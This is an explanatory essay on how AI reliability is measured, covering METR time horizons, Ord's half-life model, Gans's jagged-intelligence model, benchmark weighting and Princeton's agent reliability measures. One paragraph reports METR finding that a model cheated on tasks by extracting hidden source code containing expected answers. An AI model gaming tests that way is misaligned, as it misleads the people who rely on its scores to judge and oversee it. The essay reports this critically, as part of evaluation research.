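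Under the Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, the total number of right answers contains all the information about ability in the results. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. The model assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty, with the same slope for every task. Two test-takers with the same total therefore get the same estimate, whichever tasks they solved. But the model gives a different chance of success for each level of difficulty, and it treats every departure from that pattern as luck. If one assistant always fails at dates and another always fails at percentages, their totals can be equal even though their users need to check different things.

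Models can also perform very unevenly across tasks when their scores share a strong common factor. Suppose three assistants get 98, 94 and 90 percent of rewrites right and 54, 40 and 26 percent of calculations. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variance between the assistants, but the best of them still fails at nearly half its calculations. The analysis does not detect this unevenness because it compares each score with the average for that benchmark, which removes the difference between easy and hard tasks. The factor shows that people can rank models on a common scale, but showing that any one model is even across tasks would require comparing its scores with each other.

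### One number for a whole curve

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses one number to summarise how well an AI agent does on easier and harder tasks. METR gives agents (models that work through a task by themselves with software tools) a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in that human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

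The current suite has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR times them. Several software engineers usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Each agent then makes several attempts at each task, typically eight. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which for a task of length $t$ is equivalent to

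$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 80 percent horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ is a slope. METR therefore needs two numbers per agent to describe how success declines with task length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a curve that needs only one. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes again in human working time. As with a run of independent tasks, the chances multiply, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This gives

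$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$ and $T$ is the 50 percent horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

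If Ord were right, one figure would give the success rate at any task length. The 80 percent horizon would always be 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes and the 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322 given the noise.

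Ord's constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 less well. On its original suite of 170 tasks, METR estimated the model's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate then predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. For a 27-minute task, Ord's curve gives a 6 percent chance of failure, while METR's gives 20 percent.

Some of that gap may come from the way METR fits its curve. METR reads the 27 minutes off the fitted curve rather than measuring success on tasks of that length directly, and a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR altered the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80 percent horizon almost doubled and its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In March 2026 METR also corrected a fitting error that had lowered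 80 percent horizons generally and raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models. Both effects widen the gap between the two horizons, but doubling 27 minutes gives only 54, so they would probably have to be larger than METR found for the prediction to hold.

Newer fits also count against a constant rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. These have an extra number $k$, and one can write them as

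$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is Ord's curve. If it is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant rate in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He put $k$ at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With $k$ at 0.6, the prediction for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to about 44. Ord had expected this model to have a lower $k$ than other agents and was puzzled that the fit did not show it.

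The data don't show which curve is right at high success rates. Hamilton's Weibull curves and METR's curves fit about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. He concludes that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence, although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

### Different tasks, different half-lives

Ord suggested another explanation for the falling failure rate in a footnote to his first paper. Some tasks may be easier per minute than others. If half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, its average success rate is 72 percent on one-hour tasks, 56 percent on two-hour tasks and 47 percent on three-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the success rate would fall from 72 percent to 51 and then 37 percent. The average for the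 mixed tasks declines more slowly, even though no individual task has a falling failure rate.

In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves more generally that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any curve of METR's form whose 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon is less than a tenth of its 50 percent horizon, so Hamilton's result doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

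Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, because two runs will usually end the same way if tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. Ruiqi Zhao analyzed METR's repeated runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate within tasks. For the five leading models on the original suite, the rate seemed to rise. But this analysis depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data, and on the newer suite the evidence for a rising rate disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times.

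If the mixture explanation is correct, an agent's 50 percent horizon describes METR's suite as a whole, and a particular task may have a very different half-life. Ord's formula would then be wrong even about the averages, as in the example above. A curve fitted to the averages could still predict how many tasks of a given length the agent completes, if the suite resembles the agent's actual work, but it would be a poor guide to any single task.

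Ord's curve may thus be wrong, but METR's data support another version of the same idea. METR's March 2026 note compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve by how well each predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best one gave every model the same slope and let only the horizon differ. The note concluded that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than it is worth. That noise may partly explain why Opus 4.5 looked so odd.

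Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI models and reached a similar result. They then improved on it by replacing the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, again the same for all models. In their simpler version,

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $p_j(t)$ is model $j$'s success rate on tasks of length $t$. The slope $\beta$ and the curve $f$ are common to all models, so only the ability $\alpha_j$ differs. Once someone has estimated the common part, one number per model gives its average success rate at every length. This is the best evidence for the bolder claim, and it comes from software tasks that are far more alike than an assistant's ordinary work.

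Even there, a single number leaves out much of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian examined sets of repeated runs, each by one model on one task. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60 percent of these sets should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83 percent did. Many tasks of the same length must therefore be reliably easy or reliably hard for a given model, and readers cannot tell which from the horizon. Human time also predicts difficulty poorly between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the fitted curve is nearly flat. An improvement from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

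A horizon also depends on what counts as a failure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard set-up. For instance, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer instead of solving the task. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50 percent horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

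### What defenders concede, and where one number is enough

In a January post, METR (2026) sets narrow limits on the use of its own number. It says that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. A horizon of several hours also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths and almost no scoring errors, since even a perfect agent could not reach 99 percent if 2 percent of the tasks were broken.

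Having too few tasks is a problem at lower success rates too. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger suite, in which the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. With the larger suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

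With intervals this wide, the horizon is better for following progress over years than for comparing neighbouring models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another LessWrong post, criticises the substantial overlap between the intervals for GPT-4 and the much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart. Because the models attempted many of the same tasks, they can be compared somewhat more precisely than the separate intervals suggest. But METR agrees that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

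The trend holds despite some errors that would invalidate a comparison. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would be unchanged. METR gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months in the same post, so the trend line would shift by about half a year. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more, and METR worries about this because most of its longest tasks have only estimated times.

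One number is also enough for some decisions that cover many tasks at once. A firm that has to buy one assistant for all its staff can compare products by their average reliability over the firm's own mix of tasks, weighting failures by how serious they are if that varies. A provider can use such an average to estimate how many complaints it will have to handle, and a regulator can use it to see whether failures per million requests are rising.

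An AI's average success rate is not enough to show how much it helps once people can divide the work with it. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) models a job as a series of tasks whose success rates multiply, and lets people give each task to whoever is better at it, the person or the AI. Suppose a person succeeds 80 percent of the time at each of a job's two tasks. An AI that succeeds 99 percent of the time at the first and 50 percent at the second averages 74.5 percent. If the AI does the first task and the person does the second, the job succeeds 79 percent of the time, against 64 percent for the person alone. An AI with the same average but a 74.5 percent success rate at each task would add nothing, because the person is better at both.

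## The case that reliability belongs to the task

Dividing work between a person and an AI helps only if somebody knows which tasks the AI does well. The economist Joshua Gans starts from this point in a January 2026 paper, arguing that a user needs to know how reliable a model is at the task in hand, so "the model's accuracy" is the wrong thing to ask about. Economists have long studied buyers who can't tell a good product from a bad one. An assistant's quality also varies from one request to the next, so someone who has bought the best model still doesn't know whether to trust its next answer. Gans calls this unevenness "artificial jagged intelligence", after a phrase used by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

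### Known points and the gaps between them

The January model places every task on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answers are numbers that vary along the line in a random path called Brownian motion, so the difference between the answers to two tasks is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the answer can change noticeably even over a short distance.

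The AI has the correct answer at certain points, which lie scattered at random with an average of $\lambda$ points per unit of length. They stand for anything that makes a model dependable in some area, such as training data or documents it can look up. The average gap between neighbouring points is $1/\lambda$. For a task inside a gap, the AI draws a straight line between the known answers on either side and reads its reply off that line. In a gap of length $X$, at a distance $d$ from one end, the expected squared error is

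$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d(X-d)}{X}$$

The error is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it is $X/4$. Its average over the whole gap is $X/6$, so longer gaps have larger errors.

A user who relies on the AI for a task gets a payoff of $1 - \sigma^2/q$, where $q$ is the user's tolerance for error, and one who doesn't gets 0. Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and low when they do serious harm. Relying on the AI is worthwhile wherever $\sigma^2$ is below $q$, but users can't see where the known points are. Gans therefore starts with a "blind" user, who has to decide once whether to rely on the AI for everything. A firm that tells its staff to use an assistant by default is in roughly this position.

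### The bridge and the inspection paradox

Gans explains what happens to the blind user with a bridge. The pylons are the known points, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. Suppose that spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

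$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Bus passengers know it too: when buses come at irregular intervals, more people arrive at the stop during the long intervals than during the short ones, so the average passenger waits longer than the timetable suggests. If $m$ is the average gap and $v$ is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by $m$, then the average gap around a randomly chosen task is

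$$m(1 + v^2)$$

On the bridge, $v$ is 0.6, which gives $5 \times 1.36 = 6.8$. When the points lie at random, as in Gans's main model, $v$ is 1 and the typical task falls in a gap twice as long as the average.

The threshold for adopting the AI follows from this. A randomly chosen task lies in a gap with an average length of $2/\lambda$, and the average error is a sixth of that, so the blind user should adopt the AI only if

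$$q \geq \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

Someone who used the average gap of $1/\lambda$ would expect half the error and adopt too early.

In the bridge example, let $q$ be 1, so that the user can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres. A test that gave every span equal weight would predict an average gain of $1 - 5/6$, or 0.17 per task. The user actually loses 0.13 per task, because $1 - 6.8/6$ is negative. A user who can see the gaps can still gain 0.13 per task, averaged over all tasks, by relying on the AI only in the short ones. Relying on it near the ends of the long gaps as well, where the error is still small, raises the gain to 0.24.

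Users rarely get such a map and have to learn one by trying things. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways and faster in a narrow job with fixed templates. Cautious users may also avoid the kinds of task on which the AI once failed, so they don't find out when a new version can do them.

### What scaling changes

Developers improve their models partly by scaling, or using more data and computing power. In Gans's model, scaling adds known points everywhere. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, but the walker's is still 1.36 times the engineer's, and 80 percent of the walk is still on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why benchmark scores can keep rising while users keep running into surprising failures.

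The result is about relative unevenness, but a user's gain or loss depends on the absolute size of the errors, so unevenness can stay the same in relative terms and still stop mattering to a particular user. A walker who tolerates an average of 6 metres can now cross safely. With $q$ at 1, even the middle of a 4-metre span, where the error is exactly 1, no longer causes a loss.

Improvements don't have to be uniform either. Suppose the engineer can add one pylon to a pair of spans measuring 2 and 8 metres. If it goes in the middle of the long span, the walker's average falls from 6.8 to 3.6 metres. If it goes in the middle of the short span, the walker's average falls only to 6.6 metres. The engineer's own average is 3.3 metres in both cases, so a developer judged by that kind of average has no reason to choose the more useful improvement.

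Gans also models slower "reasoning" modes, in which an AI computes more before answering, as a second, noisy estimate of the answer. If that estimate has an error variance of 1, combining it with the first cuts the error in the middle of an 8-metre span from 2 to 0.67, and in the middle of a 2-metre span from 0.5 to 0.33. The larger error falls from four times the smaller one to twice. So jaggedness is permanent in this model only if developers do nothing except add known points evenly.

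### When a benchmark misstates the loss

The revised version of *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) applies the argument to organisations that choose an AI by its benchmark scores. Its main result is that an organisation loses more from errors than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it most often uses the AI for are the ones the AI handles worst.

One can derive this from the weighted average introduced earlier. Let $\ell_k$ be the average loss per task in task class $k$, $w_k$ the share of that class in the organisation's task mix, and $b_k$ its share in the benchmark's mix. The loss in use minus the loss on the benchmark is then

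$$\sum_k w_k \ell_k - \sum_k b_k \ell_k = \sum_k (w_k - b_k)\,\ell_k$$

Both sets of shares add up to one, so the differences $w_k - b_k$ add up to zero. If every class had the same loss, the loss-weighted sum of these differences would also be zero, whatever the organisation's mix of work. The weighted sum is positive when the classes that take up more of the organisation's work than of the benchmark tend to have high losses. If the benchmark weights all classes equally, these are the classes the organisation uses most.

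The assistant from the earlier example gets 2 percent of rewrites, 14 percent of factual questions and 46 percent of calculations wrong. On a benchmark that weights the three classes equally, its error rate is 20.7 percent. For the user who mostly wants calculations, its error rate is 32 percent, 11.3 points higher, and for the user who mostly wants rewrites, it is 10 percent, 10.7 points lower. The benchmark is therefore too optimistic for the first user and too pessimistic for the second, whereas in the January model it can only be too optimistic.

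That one-sided result requires a benchmark that weights every gap equally. Gans examines several real benchmarks in an appendix. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding, come closest because they average their component tasks with roughly equal weights. But weighting tasks equally amounts to weighting gaps equally only if the tasks that take up more of people's work also have larger errors, which averaging does not ensure. Other benchmarks deliberately focus on difficult areas. BIG-bench has 204 tasks, many of them unusual, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An average over either may well make a model look worse than it is in everyday use. Chatbot Arena, where visitors type their own requests and choose between two models' replies, is closer to real use, at least for its visitors.

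The January model also requires errors to be independent of use, since the known points fall without regard to which tasks people bring. That independence is doubtful because people have written more about popular subjects, and developers can see what their users ask for and train on it. If coverage follows use, the inspection paradox can reverse. Someone who spent 80 percent of their time on the 2-metre spans would experience an average span of 3.2 metres, below the engineer's average of 5.

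There are also reasons to expect a bias in the other direction. Developers now teach models many skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the methods that succeed. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) explains that this works well in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers, and less well in creative writing or philosophy. Benchmarks also favour programming. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a newsletter article, reports that Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared agent benchmarks with statistics on American jobs and found that the benchmarks mostly tested software development, while people's work was much more varied.

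If models are best at checkable tasks and benchmarks consist largely of those tasks, then most office workers meet Gans's condition and will see more errors than the scores suggest. This is plausible, but how many more depends on error rates for work that the benchmarks leave out. According to *The benchmark trap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, almost nobody quantifies the gap between how a benchmark weights tasks and how the system's users weight them.

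New weights also can't correct for differences in difficulty within a class. The formula uses the same loss for a class on the benchmark and for the user, although the benchmark's examples may be easier. If the assistant gets 54 percent of calculations right on the benchmark's tidy documents but only 44 percent on the second user's badly scanned bank statements, this user's overall error rate rises by another 6 points, to 38 percent.

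### Questions chosen to mislead

The choice of questions can largely determine a published figure, as an audit of health advice shows. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), and two experts rated the 250 answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports the result, published in BMJ Open, that 49.6 percent of answers were problematic (30 percent "somewhat" and 19.6 percent "highly"). The title of an article reposted on a Harvard site, TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, replaced "problematic" with "wrong" and extended the finding to AI health answers in general.

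The audit can't support such a title. Its questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all of which attract misinformation. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), Tiller and colleagues also designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards false or harmful advice. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it gives misleading questions a weight of 100 percent, and few of the questions users ask are misleading.

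Suppose hypothetically that 10 percent of answers to ordinary health questions are problematic. If one in twenty of a person's questions resembles those in the audit, about 12 percent of the answers they get will be problematic. If half do, about 30 percent will be. Some people do ask that many such questions. Someone who has just watched an advertisement for a stem cell cure may ask a leading question without meaning to, and the audit is more relevant to them than to a person who wants to know how long a cold lasts.

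The failure rate depends almost as much on the definition of failure as on the questions. Counting only highly problematic answers cuts the headline figure from about half to about a fifth. The ranking of the chatbots is even less reliable. According to TagTeam's article, Grok performed worst, with 58 percent of its answers problematic, against 52 percent for ChatGPT and 50 percent for Meta AI. Each chatbot gave 50 answers, so the counts were 29, 26 and 25, and a difference of four could easily be chance. The article also reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, so the rate depended on the subject even within this set of difficult questions.

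### What a user gains by choosing

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to a user, a wrong one costs 4, and not using the assistant is worth 0. If the assistant succeeds with probability $s$, relying on it is worth on average

$$s - 4(1-s) = 5s - 4$$

This is positive only if $s$ is above 80 percent. For the user who mostly wants calculations, the classes work out as follows.

| Task class | Success rate | Average payoff from relying | Share of this user's tasks | Contribution per task |
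|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text | 98% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.09 |
| Factual questions | 86% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Calculations from documents | 54% | −1.30 | 60% | −0.78 |
| **All tasks** | **68%** | **−0.60** | **100%** | **−0.60** |

This user loses 0.60 per task by relying on the assistant for everything. If the user knows only the overall figure of 68 percent, which is below 80, the sensible decision is not to use the assistant at all. But a user who knows the rate for each class of task can rely on the assistant for rewriting and factual questions, do the calculations without it, and gain 0.18 per task. The overall figure is enough to choose the better of the two blanket policies, but not to identify this third option, which is better than both.

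The user who mostly wants rewrites gains less from knowing the class rates. From the overall figure of 90 percent, this user would correctly decide to rely on the assistant, and doing so for everything is worth 0.50 per task. Relying on it for everything except calculations raises this to 0.63.

Gans measures the value of knowing local reliability against the result of always relying on the assistant. For the calculation-heavy user, that value would be 0.78 per task, the difference between 0.18 and −0.60. This seems too high, since the user could also stop using the assistant and lose nothing. Compared with that alternative, the knowledge is worth 0.18.

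The benefit also depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer is still worth 1 and a wrong one loses $c$, relying on the assistant is worthwhile above a success rate of $c/(1+c)$. When $c$ is 1, the threshold is 50 percent. All three classes are above it, so both users should rely on the assistant for everything and the class rates don't change any decision. When $c$ is 100, the threshold is about 99 percent and no class reaches it. Separate rates are useful when the threshold lies between them, so they can matter a great deal to one user and not at all to another with the same tasks.

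Suppose the second user can also check calculations. Each check reduces the user's gain by 0.30 and always catches an error, so a wrong result causes no further loss. A checked calculation is then worth $0.54 - 0.30$, or 0.24, and checking all of them raises the user's gain from 0.18 to about 0.32 per task. An assistant that gets nearly half its calculations wrong is still useful for calculations if they are easy enough to check.

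The average for a class of requests can hide the same kind of variation as the overall figure. If half of the factual questions have a success rate of 98 percent and the other half 74 percent, their average is still 86 percent, but relying on the assistant for the harder half loses money. A user who could tell the halves apart would gain 0.45 per factual question instead of 0.30. The same reasoning supports dividing classes further, down to the single request, but nobody can measure a success rate on a request that comes up once. In the revised paper, Gans asks only that providers report performance by task category so that organisations can apply their own weights.

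### The consultants' experiment

Gans draws his most direct evidence of jaggedness from an experiment with management consultants, first released as a working paper in 2023 and now published in *Organization Science* as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using realistic tasks that the firm's senior staff designed. They measured how well the consultants did on similar tasks, then randomly gave them no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

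Dell'Acqua and colleagues considered eighteen of the tasks, ranging from creative to analytical work, to be within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with the AI completed 12.2 percent more of these tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced significantly better results. They selected another task because they considered it beyond GPT-4, and on that task consultants with the AI were 19 percent less likely to reach the correct solution. An online summary, Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), describes this task as a business case that required people to combine a spreadsheet with interviews. It reports success rates of 84.5 percent without AI and 60.0 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with AI, so the 19 percent is a difference in percentage points.

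The consultants were specialists doing familiar work, yet they still relied on GPT-4 on a task where it made them perform worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI's plausible wrong answers. The result also fits the earlier model, in which the crossover point is a person's own success rate, because the consultants were very good at this task without help.

The experiment is better evidence that using GPT-4 hurt performance on some tasks than that such tasks were common. Only one task was outside GPT-4's abilities, and the researchers picked it because they expected the AI to do badly, so the eighteen-to-one split isn't evidence of how often such tasks come up in a consultant's ordinary week. The researchers also measured people working with GPT-4, so the 19-point drop combines the model's mistakes with people's failure to catch them. GPT-4 is also now several generations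 old. A current model might well solve that business case, and the experiment can't be used to predict which tasks it would fail instead.

### Is jaggedness shrinking?

In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a jaggedness index in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. It measures how unevenly a model performs across tasks, relative to people. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. They cap the result at 3 in either direction so that one superhuman score doesn't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks. It is zero if the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same number of standard deviations on every task.

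Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with one mathematics test and one set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 and 0.47 above average, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to measure a trend, and the choice of tests helped to produce the fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 points available in mathematics, so its successor had little room to improve there, while the puzzle score had room to rise from 41 to 75 percent.

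The index also differs slightly from the variation that matters in the payoff calculation, because it is closer to a measure of how much a model's performance surprises people. A model that found exactly the same tasks difficult as people do would have an index of zero, even if its success rates ranged widely. Its users would at least know where to be careful, because it would fail where they expect a person to fail. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the success rate as well as the index.

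Other recent evidence suggests that large differences between tasks remain. For example, METR found much shorter time horizons for visual computer use than for software. But this evidence covers only one stage of development, so it doesn't show whether the differences are growing or shrinking.

For users, the direction of the trend may matter less than how high the error rates still are. Suppose the error rates in the three-class example all halve, to 1, 7 and 23 percent. The highest is still 23 times the lowest, but the user who mostly wants calculations now gains 0.20 per task by relying on the assistant for everything, instead of losing 0.60. The assistant's reliability on calculations, 77 percent, is still just below the threshold of 80. If the error rates halve again, every class is above the threshold and this user no longer needs to tell the classes apart. Someone who loses 20 from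 each mistake instead of 4 has a threshold of about 95 percent, and should still do the calculations without the assistant unless they can check them easily.

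## The case that reliability is several properties, not one rate

Even a separate success rate for every kind of task would leave out some of what people mean by reliability. Two assistants may get the same share of calculations right, although one fails at the same calculations every time and the other at different ones each day. One may flag its doubtful answers while the other sounds equally sure of everything. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that an average success rate hides such differences and that testers should measure them separately. Because they study agents, which can issue refunds or delete files as well as answer questions, they also ask how much damage a failure does.

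Rabanser and colleagues think that nobody can apply the engineering definition of reliability to agents yet, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may meet any web page or request, and the software around it keeps changing. Zhao's answer is to state whose tasks a figure covers. Rabanser and colleagues instead propose measures that testers can calculate now, based on concerns that recur in safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways.

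### Twelve measures in four groups

All the measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of the same task go the same way? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does the agent keep its success rate when conditions change? | Faults in tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
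| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each of $T$ tasks several times. If $p_1$ is the share of runs in which the agent solves the first task, $p_2$ the share for the second and so on, the score is

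$$\frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

A task counts 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if the agent solves it exactly half the time.

Suppose a steady agent always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two, while an erratic agent solves each of the ten 80 percent of the time. Both are 80 percent accurate, but the steady agent scores 1.0 for consistency and the erratic agent scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. If someone picks a task at random and runs it five times, the steady agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding every time, and the erratic agent has a 33 percent chance ($0.8^5$). But the erratic agent would almost always succeed at least once in five runs, so its user can often get a right answer by trying again, if they can recognise one. The steady agent's user can learn which two tasks to do without it.

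The paper's preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, giving 0 to every task whose runs did not all end the same way, even one solved four times out of five. The group explains in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where it publishes its scores, that the formula used a variance estimate meant for inferring a larger population from a small sample, when the aim was only to describe the observed runs. In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency between 30 and 75 percent. The current scores, averaged over the study's two benchmarks, range from 55 to 87 percent. The older range makes agents look more erratic than they were, though the correction may not explain the whole change, because the group also added models and repaired its test set-up.

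The corrected measure probably errs slightly in the other direction, giving scores that are too high, because a few runs can agree by luck. Over five runs, the erratic agent would score 0.49 on average rather than 0.36.

The other consistency measures compare what the agent does from run to run, which matters mostly to people who audit its work or pay for it. For resources such as cost and time, the score is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. An agent whose costs have a standard deviation of half their mean would score about 0.61.

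Robustness is a ratio of success rates. For reworded instructions (prompt robustness), it is

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with rewording}}{\text{accuracy with the original wording}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose success rate drops from 80 to 60 percent when tasks are reworded scores 0.75, the second rate divided by the first. Because the formula compares two averages, opposite changes can cancel out. If rewording turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the agent scores a perfect 1, even though the outcome changed on 20 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues criticise accuracy for hiding this kind of inconsistency.

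### What the tests found

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

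The protocol calls for five runs of each task. The testers also had GPT-4o reword each task five times, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They introduced faults into a fifth of the agent's tool calls and changed details such as date formats and data field names. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Some variation remains even then, partly because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. Assistants in everyday use normally run at a higher temperature, so their users may see less consistency than the testers did.

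The following scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and *Provider* page for Google. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure on GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 52.5% | 76.2% | 62.8% |
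| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Google's Flash model improved on every measure except discrimination, which fell almost to the level of guessing. GPT-5.5 handled rewording best but was the least consistent of the five models. Its consistency of 0.60 implies that between 42 and 63 percent of the questions had mixed results over five runs, depending on how the runs split. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the range is 17 to 25 percent. None of these results can be worked out from the accuracy figures.

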